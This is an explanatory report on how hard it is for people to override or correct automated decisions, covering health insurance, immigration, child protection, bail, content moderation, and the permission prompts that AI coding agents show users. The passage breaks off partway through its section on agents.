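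If the results were deleted, a hospital could no longer check how often its radiologists were right to disagree with the AI, and a patient harmed by a careless override would lose evidence. Marking suspicious areas may reduce errors while keeping the record. In another session, the AI's "abnormal" results came with a box around the suspicious area. The radiologists wrongly accepted 20.7% of the false "normal" results in that session, compared with 33.0% without boxes, even though they expected the results to stay on file. This session always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

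### Targets for staying close to a prediction

An employer can also discourage overrides by measuring how often, or how far, staff depart from the system. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated such a case at NaviHealth in a 2023 series, reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. NaviHealth manages nursing-home stays for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020.

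NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need to stay. A case manager enters the patient's details, runs the algorithm and decides whether to ask for more days or recommend that payment stop. A doctor employed by NaviHealth makes the final decision.

Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that case managers' goal in 2022 was to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 the goal became less than 1%. It applied to each manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay no more than 101 days in total.

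One case manager had 27 patients on her list. If the algorithm had predicted 17 days for each, as it did for one of them, she would have had 459 predicted days and fewer than five extra days to share among all 27. A single patient who caught pneumonia and stayed another week would have put her over the limit, unless others left early. A target like this allows any single override, but each extra day she requests for one patient leaves less room for the next, so overriding gets harder as she uses up her allowance.

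Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late. She and two other former case managers said the company turned down most of their requests for longer stays. That would discourage requests even without a target, because a case manager who expects a refusal sees little chance of helping the patient by asking.

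UnitedHealth said it was false that NaviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria. According to NaviHealth, the 1% target was one of several performance measures, and supervisors would look into the reasons when a case manager missed it. The company also said it did not apply the target to individual patients.

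The documents are good evidence that the target existed. The claims about punishment rest on former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously, and nobody has published a count of how many stays ended too early because of the target. Case managers also did not always meet it. According to one internal presentation, they met it early in 2023 but were above it by the summer.

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against denials based on nH Predict, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023). UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum said the suit "has no merit".

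The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is not the error rate for all denials, although headlines have used it that way. In late September 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reported that the case had survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, wrote that UnitedHealth was still defending the suit.

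### Protection for clinicians who override

In 2023 the hospital at UC Davis planned to introduce the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe, a union representative, used a right under the nurses' contract to request a formal discussion with the hospital's leaders before the device arrived. She asked how it would work on different body types and how quickly nurses would have to respond to its alerts. She told Scientific American that she got few clear answers.

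The hospital went ahead with a trial but stopped using the device after about a year. Beebe said nurses had been noticing problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis said the device's alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Neither attributed the decision to the contract. A right to discuss a device in advance also does not protect a nurse who later ignores one of its alerts, though nurses could use that right to negotiate such protection before they need it.

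Since 2024, Medicare has required insurers to decide coverage according to each patient's circumstances. Insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but they cannot end payment on that prediction alone, and a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. The rule gives a case manager a legal argument for requesting more days. But a performance target can still deter her from making the request, because the rule only governs the grounds for a denial.

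UC Davis's stated policy of disciplining nurses only for blatant breaches comes closer to protecting the person who overrides. It should reduce the punishment nurses expect for a mistaken override while keeping the call to a doctor, who might catch the mistake. To test such a promise, a hospital could survey nurses on what they think would happen to them after a mistaken override, then compare how often they challenge alerts, and how often they are right, before and after announcing it.

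## What happens when officials and judges must explain a disagreement?

Caseworkers in UK immigration enforcement use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches the Home Office's records and recommends people for the next immigration action. They can accept or reject each recommendation, but must explain their decision only if they reject it.

### Two paths through IPIC

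The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a training manual that the department disclosed with parts blacked out, describes the process:

1. The official picks a region from a menu. To switch to another region later, she must clear her browser's stored data or open a private window.
2. She searches for tasks and opens one from a list.
3. She reviews the recommendation and accepts it, rejects it or puts it on hold.
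4. Accepting takes a click. To reject, she ticks reasons on the screen and writes an explanation.
5. She can change her decision afterwards, but has longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year requesting documents about the tool. In *Automating the hostile environment*, it argues that the tool's design pushes officials towards accepting its output. It asks what would stop staff with targets and backlogs from approving everything, since that is much less work.

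Requiring a written explanation only for disagreements is a clear case of override friction. Suppose an official sees 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and each explanation takes three minutes. If she rejects all ten, she spends half an hour more than a colleague who accepts everything. Participants in the emissions experiment missed more errors when, as here, only rejecting took extra work.

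Privacy International also says the longer period for changing a rejection pushes officials towards accepting, but it could push them either way. An official who is unsure may prefer to reject, because she can still reverse that decision later. An official who accepts in haste and has second thoughts the next week may be too late to correct the mistake.

### What the Home Office says

The Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024) records the position the Home Office set out when someone complained about its answers to a freedom-of-information request. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK. The Home Office said that IPIC applies "business rules" that include or exclude records on set conditions, and that it was not trained on data. The department also said that staff make the final decision and that it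 encourages them to reject recommendations they think inappropriate. It added, "There are no targets on levels of accept and rejects."

IPIC differs in this way from NaviHealth's system, where case managers had a target for staying close to the algorithm's prediction. However, a target for completed cases would also discourage rejections.

The point about rules matters less here, because fixed rules also produce wrong results when the records are wrong. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which Home Office records listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

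Accepting a recommendation in IPIC has no effect until staff also enter the action in the main casework system. The Home Office described this step as a safeguard, but it is also the department's best answer to the charge that rejecting takes more effort than accepting. If the same official has to do both, accepting may take more work in total than rejecting. If a colleague enters the action, or the official does it later, accepting is still easier at the moment of decision. The second step also gives someone another chance to notice a mistake, if they read the file again.

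The two sides also disagree about how much depends on the click. The Home Office says that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next, and doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention deportations, bail conditions and the scheme under which EU citizens apply to stay in the UK. The commissioner accepted the Home Office's account, but he was deciding whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret, so he didn't need to find out how carefully officials review recommendations.

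### The complaint to the regulator

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Privacy International argues that, if so, some decisions may in effect be fully automated, in breach of UK data protection law. The complaint also covers transparency, the amount of data involved and how long the Home Office keeps it.

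Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the commissioner was investigating. Privacy International had asked him to order the Home Office to stop processing personal data with the two tools. The article also reports that officials carried out more than 1,700 reviews with the tagging tool over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day, which is one of the few figures on the tools' use.

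No decision on the complaint appears to be public as of early December 2026. IPIC seems to have remained in use, since *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), an October report for the Open Rights Group, lists it among the tools that the immigration system is testing or using.

### What the design shows without results

The manual is good evidence that rejecting a recommendation takes more effort on screen than accepting one. It doesn't show how often officials accept wrong recommendations, or whether they would accept fewer of them if rejecting took one click.

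The Home Office could test whether requiring a written explanation suppresses corrections or prevents mistakes by dropping the requirement in some randomly chosen regions. Experienced caseworkers would then review a sample of cases in which officials had accepted or rejected the tool's recommendation, without seeing what it had recommended. If officials rejected more recommendations in the regions without the requirement and the reviewers agreed with those rejections, the requirement had been suppressing corrections. If the reviewers disagreed with most of them, it had been preventing mistakes. The department already tests random samples of data from the tool's features and rules each year. These checks may reveal a faulty rule, but they wouldn't show whether an official has stopped reading the cases.

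A separate failure at the UK border shows why a lack of recorded objections is poor evidence that a system works. In October 2024, the Home Office introduced Helios, a system for checking travellers against watch lists. Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected wrong records in real time. Helios users had to report errors to the original data's owner, but had no dedicated way to do so. The department also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026).

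In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old correction team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office acknowledged that other errors may have gone unreported because staff did not know how to report them. In November 2026, the ICO reprimanded the department, finding that the failings could have led to travellers being wrongly held for further checks. The number of corrections made would have given a misleadingly good impression of Helios's data.

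### Wrong risk scores at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence on what staff do when an output is wrong and they need permission to override it. Its hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect. Call workers decide whether the county should investigate each report ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that the county cannot investigate every call and that an investigation burdens the family, but that a child can die if the county fails to recognise a real danger.

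Allegheny County gives call workers a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate how likely the children are to come to harm. Call workers need a supervisor's approval to screen out a call with one of the highest scores, so the friction applies to overrides that could be fatal if they are mistaken.

Some time after the tool's launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so call workers had seen wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control create groups they can compare. It would have been unethical to show call workers false scores on purpose.

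De-Arteaga and colleagues found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Suppose two calls show the same high score, but the second should have scored much lower. A worker who simply obeys the screen will treat the two alike, while one who also weighs what the caller said and the family's records will more often screen out the second, as the staff in the study did.

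Staff decisions changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so staff were not just ignoring it. The researchers also looked for differences by race and income in how staff followed its recommendations, and found that the tool had not significantly narrowed or widened existing disparities.

This is encouraging for human oversight, and it suggests that overriding can still be useful when staff need permission. But the study can't show how the approval requirement affected corrections. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar calls with and without it. Without the requirement, staff might have corrected even more of the wrong scores, or they might have corrected fewer if some corrections came from supervisors who spotted a problem when a call worker asked for approval.

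The fault also affected cases in which particular inputs were wrong, rather than a random sample, and those families may have differed from others in ways that made call workers more or less inclined to follow a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that many of the errors were mild and that the displayed scores were still reasonably informative, so the study provides less evidence about how staff would handle a badly wrong score. A repeated fault may also be easier to notice than an isolated one. They cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after watching it make the same mistake several times.

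"Wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to a particular child's safety. The result also does not mean that most overrides were good. In an invented case with 1,000 calls, 50 have a miscalculated score. If staff override 30% of the miscalculated scores and 20% of the others, they override 15 miscalculated scores and 190 correctly calculated ones. They are distinguishing between the two to some extent, but more than nine in ten of their overrides are of correctly calculated scores.

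### Judges who must give a reason

In US criminal courts, a judge decides whether someone who has been arrested goes home or stays in jail until trial. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider the score in this decision. Release without paying money first became the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

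Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Kentucky law significantly changed the kind of bail judges set, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased somewhat, so not all the overrides the law prevented had been mistakes.

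The Kentucky judges' drift back to their old ways is the most informative result about friction, because it happened while the requirement was still in force. In the trial of antibiotic prompts, by contrast, much of the benefit faded after the prompts had stopped. By the hundredth time, writing a few words of explanation may take so little effort that it hardly discourages judges from overriding the default. But the law introduced the mandatory score, the default and the required reason together, so we can't tell from these figures how much the required reason contributed, even at the start.

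Studies of bail elsewhere have also found smaller effects than reformers expected. In a brief review of this research, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that some studies found no effect on incarceration, and that researchers attribute these results largely to wide variation in how closely judges follow the recommendations.

This variation can also affect defendants unequally. One of the studies in their review found that the gap in incarceration between black and white defendants grew after a risk tool was introduced, because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often and because judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends across Kentucky. The size of any gap is therefore uncertain, but a court that collects reasons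 should at least compare them across groups. "Flight risk" might be a sound reason in each case where judges give it, even if they give it far more often for one group than for another with the same scores.

### Most judges override badly, and a few do it well

Requiring judges to explain why they disagree with an algorithm could suppress useful corrections if they know things it doesn't, or prevent harm if they mostly act on bias or hunches. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured which description of judges is closer to the truth.

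The difficulty is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. An invented judge with 1,000 cases shows why this matters. She releases 700 people. The algorithm, if allowed to release the same number, would agree with her about 600 of them but swap the other 100 for people she detained:

| Defendants | Number | Later misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 600 | 90 |
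| Only the judge would release | 100 | 50 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 100 | Unknown |
| Both would detain | 200 | Not needed |

The judge's releases led to 140 cases of misconduct. The algorithm's releases would have led to 90 plus the unknown number, so her overrides increased misconduct if that number is below 50 and reduced it if it is above 50.

Economists who study bail commonly estimate the missing number from the outcomes of other judges' cases. Many courts assign cases roughly at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and the more lenient judges release some people of the kind that a stricter colleague would detain. If a quarter of those people misbehaved, the missing number would be about 25. The algorithm's total would then be 115, and the judge's overrides would have caused 25 extra cases of misconduct without releasing any more people. This estimate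 depends on the assumption that the defendants are comparable.

Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental tools for this problem and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than choosing at random which recommendations to reverse. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Angelova and colleagues also looked at what set the better judges apart. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events, though the researchers call this evidence suggestive. A judge who overreacts might, for example, become stricter with everyone for a few weeks after a defendant she released commits a serious crime.

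### Friction for some reviewers

If a judge's overrides are no better than random, anything that makes her override less often should improve her decisions, almost regardless of which overrides it deters. For a judge in the top tenth, a requirement to explain overrides deters some that would have been better than the algorithm's choice. Requiring the same form from every judge would therefore improve some judges' decisions and worsen others'.

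The proportion of judges in each group isn't enough to determine which effect is larger overall. Suppose nine judges in ten are weaker, each override by a weaker judge does one unit of harm, and each override by a stronger judge does ten units of good. If all the judges overrode equally often and a new form deterred the same share of overrides from everyone, the form would make the court's decisions slightly worse overall, even though it would improve those of most judges. If each override by a stronger judge did only five units of good, the form would improve the court's decisions overall.

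Requiring reasons could in principle work better than making every override equally hard, because the requirement is easier to meet for someone who has a reason. A judge who knows that the defendant has just found a stable home can quickly write that down. A judge who is reacting to last month's headlines has nothing specific to write, and may reconsider. The requirement would then burden weaker judges more than stronger ones, as useful friction should. But writing a stock phrase is quicker than giving a specific reason or reconsidering, and Kentucky's experience gives few grounds for optimism. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges override, not how their overrides change when a court asks them to explain.

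A court could also ask only its weaker judges for fuller reasons, but it would first have to identify them. Even if it were clear which overrides were right, a judge who decided by tossing a coin would get at least 15 out of 25 right about one time in five. A court that exempted judges based on only 25 overrides would therefore exempt many who had just been lucky. Judges may also have aims that a measure of misconduct leaves out, such as keeping a parent at home with young children, and might reasonably object to being ranked on only one aim.

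The hotline and bail studies tested different abilities, although their results seem to conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff departed more often from miscalculated scores than from correct ones. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges' overrides beat the algorithm's own choices. A call worker could easily pass the first test and fail the second, as the invented hotline example shows.

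### Who reads the reason, and who learns the result

The hotline, the immigration office and the courts also differ in what happens after someone disagrees:

| | IPIC | Allegheny County hotline | Bail in Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves an override | Nobody; the official decides | A supervisor, for the highest scores | Nobody; the judge decides |
| Who reads the reason | Not publicly known | The supervisor, before the decision takes effect | Possibly the lawyers or a higher court |
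| What may come to light later | Mistaken enforcement, if the person challenges it | What an investigation finds; harm after a screened-out call only if someone reports it | Misconduct by people released; nothing about people detained |

The hotline's arrangement demands the most from the person who disagrees, but it is the only one that ensures someone considers the objection while it can still change the decision. An IPIC official who writes a careful paragraph may never hear whether anyone read it. That probably affects what she writes. Doctors in Riyadh filled boxes that nobody read with nonsense, while inappropriate prescribing fell among doctors who knew that colleagues could see their reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people answerable to others reduced automation bias, and suggest that this may matter for judges, who are often elected.

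None of these people reliably finds out whether they were right. A judge learns of her mistakes only among the defendants she released, which could teach her to override in only one direction. Hotline workers usually have no investigation to learn from when a call is screened out. Allegheny County found its faulty scores by checking the tool's calculations. Researchers could learn from those scores because the county was open about the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues describe such openness as uncommon.

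## What does it take to reverse an automated moderation decision?

A social network's moderation system stores earlier decisions and applies them to new posts, so it can repeat a single mistake on every copy of a picture, whereas a judge who wrongly departs from a risk score affects one defendant. Someone who restores one post may therefore leave in place the stored decision that will remove the next copy.

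### The path of a post

Much of the public evidence concerns Facebook and Instagram, because their owner, Meta, answers questions from the Oversight Board, a body it created to review its moderation decisions. Software on these platforms scans a post when it goes up or later. It can remove the post, cover it with a warning screen, send it to a human moderator or leave it alone. Users can also report posts.

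Users can appeal when Meta removes their post or takes no action on something they reported. Moderators handle most appeals, while Meta's own specialists handle escalated cases. Users can then appeal to the Oversight Board, which takes up very few cases. Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board* describes how the company extended this option to escalated decisions in 2023. As of August 2024, users could take more than 200,000 escalated decisions to the Board.

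Users cannot reverse an automated moderation decision themselves, so a reversal requires effort from both the user, who has to reach a reviewer, and the reviewer, who has to act.

| Stage | Who can reverse the decision | What it takes | What the correction reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | A moderator | Seconds or minutes, and perhaps a lower accuracy score | The post |
| Appeal | A moderator, if one reads it in time | A request from the user | The post |
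| Escalation | Meta's specialists | Getting their attention | The post, and sometimes the stored decision |
| Oversight Board | A majority of the Board | Selection from a very large number of appeals | The post, and identical ones where Meta finds this feasible |

### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police but showed three officers kicking and beating someone on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later. It had three views by then, and nobody had reported it.

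The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains why the cartoon disappeared. Meta keeps "Media Matching Service banks", collections of pictures and videos that reviewers have already judged. Software turns each item into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and looks for matches among new or existing posts. Depending on the bank, Meta may delete a matching post, add a warning screen or leave the post alone because a reviewer has already cleared the image. A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon into a bank for criminal organisations, so the software deleted copies of it.

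Meta said two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this bank. This requirement protects against a mistake by one reviewer, but much less against a misreading that both are likely to make.

Companies also share some hashes with each other. In its comment on the case, CDT (2022), a US digital-rights group, noted that Meta takes part in a shared hash database run by an industry forum on terrorism. CDT thought the cartoon was probably in an in-house bank, but a mistaken entry in a shared database could affect several platforms at once.

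Users appealed 215 of the removals, and reviewers sided with them 210 times (98%). Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank. The user in the Board's case was evidently among the five who lost. Meta kept that user's comment down under a different rule, on violence and incitement, and later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

Meta had software to flag banked images with many successful appeals, and it alerted an engineering team to the cartoon around the time the comment was removed. A month later, nobody had reviewed the cartoon. Meta took it out of the bank, restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts only after the Board selected the case.

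The reviewers who handled the appeals overrode the software almost every time, so reluctance to override it cannot explain why the removals continued. They could correct only the post in front of them, so making that easier would have changed almost nothing. This also wasted Meta's time. If each appeal took a minute, 215 appeals would take more than three and a half hours, far longer than looking at the image again.

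Appeals also don't help users who never file one. Meta worked out how many copies it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number. If one user in 50 appealed, Meta removed 10,750 copies, and the 210 successful appeals restored about 2% of them.

### What Meta changed

The Board's ruling on the comment was binding on Meta, but its three wider recommendations were not. It recommended that Meta re-examine banked images when many users appealed and won, limit the time between flagging such an image and removing it from the bank, and publish error rates for its banks under each content policy.

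Meta agreed to the first two in part. Its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that Meta expected more of its teams to adopt. Once a small number of appeals succeed and make up a reasonable share of the total, this feature pauses action on a group of matching items until someone reviews them. Staff can then move a cleared image into an "ignore" bank, which stops the software from removing it again. For some established banks, teams were already picking out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

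Meta refused to publish the error rates. It argued that figures for individual banks could confuse people, partly because a later step may correct an error made in an earlier one. That is a fair point about a single post, but in the cartoon case the later step corrected 210 errors without fixing their cause.

In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta says it now pauses enforcement when its software detects many matches for a banked item. If reviewers do not finish checking the item within a target time, enforcement stops permanently.

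Under the new procedure, removals stop if staff are too busy to read an alert, whereas in 2022 they continued. However, a surge of matches can also come from people spreading a video that does break the rules, and a late review would then leave it up. Meta gave the procedure to the Board in confidence, so outsiders cannot judge how well the deadline balances these risks. The trigger also depends on volume, so a wrongly banked picture that only a few people post might never set it off.

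Correcting a bank may leave a mistaken rule in place. In a 2025 decision on symbols used by hate groups, the Oversight Board asked for an alarm that would show when a banned symbol was leading to many wrongful removals. Meta replied in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) that its existing system already covered pictures of symbols in the relevant banks. But removing a picture from a bank does not remove the symbol from Meta's list, which moderators keep applying to other pictures. Meta had not systematically audited two of its three groups of symbols, and said it would assess whether a clearer process for adding and removing symbols was feasible.

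### Reports and appeals that nobody reads

Unlike the cartoon's appeals, the appeal in the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) never reached a person. An Instagram user had reported an AI-generated nude image that resembled a public figure from India. No reviewer looked at the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it and the image stayed up. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image after the Board selected the case, and added it to a matching bank after the Board asked why it had not done so.

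Meta told the Board that a report about anything except child sexual abuse material can close without human review if the software does not detect a high likelihood of a violation and no reviewer gets to the report within 48 hours. A low estimate from the software can therefore keep a report from reaching the people who could correct it. Reporting and appealing took the user little effort, but neither could change anything while nobody read the reports or appeals.

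The same decision covers an image resembling an American public figure. Meta had already added an identical picture to its bank of images to remove, so its software took this one down automatically. The uploader's appeal also closed without review. The Board agreed with the removal, so automatic closure preserved a correct decision in this case, as well as the wrong decision to leave the other image up.

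The two images also show a drawback of making it harder to add images to banks. Meta generally required its internal teams to approve adding this kind of image, because banking "may carry over-enforcement risks". Such a check might have kept the Colombian cartoon out. But Meta had banked the American image because of press coverage, and the Indian image had received none. Without press coverage, a woman would have to find and report every copy of her image herself.

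The Board warned that even a 48-hour wait can do serious harm with images like these. It made no recommendation on automatic closure because it did not know enough about how Meta used the practice across its other policies.

Reviewers' time is scarce, and using it for one safeguard can weaken another. In a later case, Meta took down a Facebook page and four of its posts as hateful. According to the Oversight Board, six reviewers upheld the removal of the posts on appeal, including the one who had originally removed them. The appeal about the page closed automatically. Meta reversed all these decisions once the Board took the case.

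The Board then recommended that reviewers not judge appeals against their own decisions, as long as this did not cause more appeals to be closed without review. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* still listed the proposal as under assessment in June 2026. The condition makes sense because having fewer eligible reviewers could leave more appeals waiting past the deadline.

Users who lose a whole account have more at stake. The Oversight Board (2026) raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts, although it upheld the ban in the case before it, which involved severe threats against a journalist. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that the case drew more than 750 public comments, many from users who believed that no human had been involved, even on appeal. People with grievances are the most likely to comment,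 and they cannot see who handled their case, so the comments do not show how often no human is involved.

### When moderators can reverse a bot themselves

On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit, with help from bots that apply simple rules such as keyword filters. A volunteer who disagrees with a bot can reverse its decision without waiting for the author to appeal. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement using about 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits over five years. They counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken conflicting actions on it.

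The headline result that moderators disputed one case in seven is based on the share of actions that were part of disputes, 13.54%. A disputed comment has at least two actions by definition, so the 578,251 actions in disputes can belong to at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or roughly 8%.

Disputes involving bots made up 46% of the disputed actions. Alipour and colleagues also report that 87% of sequences began with a bot and ended with a human. That figure would make sense as a share of the disputes involving bots. It cannot be a share of all disputes, since more than half of the disputed actions came from disputes without a bot. When a bot acted first, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and a human usually restored it.

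Many of these errors came from crude filters. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched "tren". Another removed "fellow europoor here", a joke about Europeans, as racism. A volunteer can restore such a comment quickly, but unless someone edits the filter, it will catch the same word again. This is the same problem as in the cartoon case, on a smaller scale, even though the people making the corrections are much closer to the rule.

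Bots took about 1.9 million actions in total. If each dispute with a bot consisted of one bot action and one human action, people disputed about 7% of these actions, so the figures do not show that bots are usually wrong. The other 93% includes correct removals and mistakes that nobody noticed. In some political subreddits, moderators rarely reversed removals triggered by words such as "idiot", even when the author was describing himself.

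In disputes between two humans, the person who reversed a decision had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer than the person who made it. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. It may also mean that newer moderators hesitate to contradict senior ones, which would leave some of the senior moderators' mistakes undisputed.

The communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and most dealt with political or controversial subjects, where disagreement is probably more common than elsewhere on Reddit. The researchers left out data from after November 2022 to avoid the effects of ChatGPT, so the bots in the study are mostly older and simpler than today's moderation models.

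### Thirty seconds and an accuracy score

Paid moderators can face a risk that Reddit's volunteers mostly don't, because their employer grades their decisions. In *The Trauma Floor*, a 2019 report for The Verge, Casey Newton described a site in Phoenix where staff of the contractor Cognizant moderated Facebook posts. A moderator spent less than 30 seconds on each item and might handle 400 in a day. Facebook selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 weekly decisions for audit, and the accuracy target was 95%. Moderators could lose their jobs over a few errors a week.

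A moderator with 60 audited decisions can make at most three errors and still meet the target. Someone who is right exactly 95% of the time will make four or more errors, and so miss the target, in about 35% of weeks by chance alone.

A score of this kind measures agreement with an auditor, which is useful because users should not get different answers depending on who reviews their post. But a moderator who thinks a picture of a beating is satire has under 30 seconds to consider whether the auditor will agree. If she expects auditors to favour the obvious reading, removing the picture is safer for her even when she believes it should stay. Like the case managers at NaviHealth, she may be free to disagree in any one case but face consequences if she does so often.

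There is little public evidence on what happens when software suggests a label to a paid moderator. The Oversight Board noted in its cartoon decision that matching banks can also guide people reviewing a banked image. It is not publicly known whether the reviewers who handled the 215 appeals saw such guidance, but if they did, they rejected it 210 times. Participants in the emissions experiment missed more errors when correcting the AI took extra work, though they had no auditor to satisfy and no job to lose. A platform could test the effect on moderators by hiding the suggested label from some of them at random and having specialists judge the results.

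### The European right to a human decision

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain about a moderation decision free of charge for at least six months after it is made. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain. Platforms may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

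Closing a complaint because nobody read it within 48 hours would be hard to reconcile with that rule, although the Instagram case arose in India, where the Act does not apply. But an employee who approves the software's answer after a five-second glance might satisfy the words "not solely" without exercising much judgement. The rule also concerns only the individual complaint. In the cartoon case, people decided the appeals, nearly always correctly, so a similar failure could occur in Europe even if a human handled every complaint.

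Users in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts cases about Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The Oversight Board's trust created it, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024*. The platforms do not have to follow these bodies' decisions. According to the European Commission, the bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. As with the NaviHealth appeals, the 52% is not an error rate for all decisions.

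Platforms are shifting the balance between human and automated moderation in different directions. In August 2025, TikTok put several hundred UK moderation jobs at risk as it moved work to AI and to other offices. Meta describes a "company-wide shift away from automated detection in favor of user reports", which it links to making fewer mistakes. Meta's shift should reduce wrongful removals like the cartoon's, but it also means more harmful posts will stay up until somebody reports them and a reviewer reads the report, which is where the process failed in the Instagram case.

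AI could read the reports that no human has time for, and a quick automated reading may well be better than none. It is less clear how to tell whether an AI reviewer has decided a contested case correctly. Alipour and colleagues asked six language models to approve or remove comments from the Reddit logs. The best model scored 0.61 on comments that human moderators had not disputed among themselves and 0.51 on those they had, on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. Today's models are stronger than those tested, but the test treated the decision of whichever moderator had acted last as the right answer in each dispute, so even a perfect score would only have shown that a model could predict who prevailed.

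## How hard is it to stop an AI agent or withdraw a model?

Moderation software usually acts first, and people correct it afterwards. An AI agent can ask its user for permission before it acts, which gives the user a chance to prevent a mistake that can't be undone. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, because coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on their computers every day.

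### What happens after "no"

OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff run Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. A permission request then goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses its next action, such as running a command.
2. If the action stays inside the sandbox, it goes ahead.
3. If the action would cross the boundary, the agent pauses and shows the user what it wants to do.
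4. The user refuses, approves the action once, or approves that type of action for the rest of the session.

Other tools offer more choices. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists some that let users edit an action before approving it and others that ask users to approve a whole plan before work starts. Users can also interrupt an agent while it works or try to undo what it did.

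| User's choice | Effort now | Effort later |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once | One click | Answering the next prompt |
| Approve always | One click | None, unless a bad action slips through |
| Refuse | One click | Telling the agent what to do instead, and checking that it does |
| Interrupt | One click, if the user is watching | Working out what is finished, then redirecting the agent |
| Undo | Seconds if a saved copy exists | Redoing the lost work; some effects are permanent |

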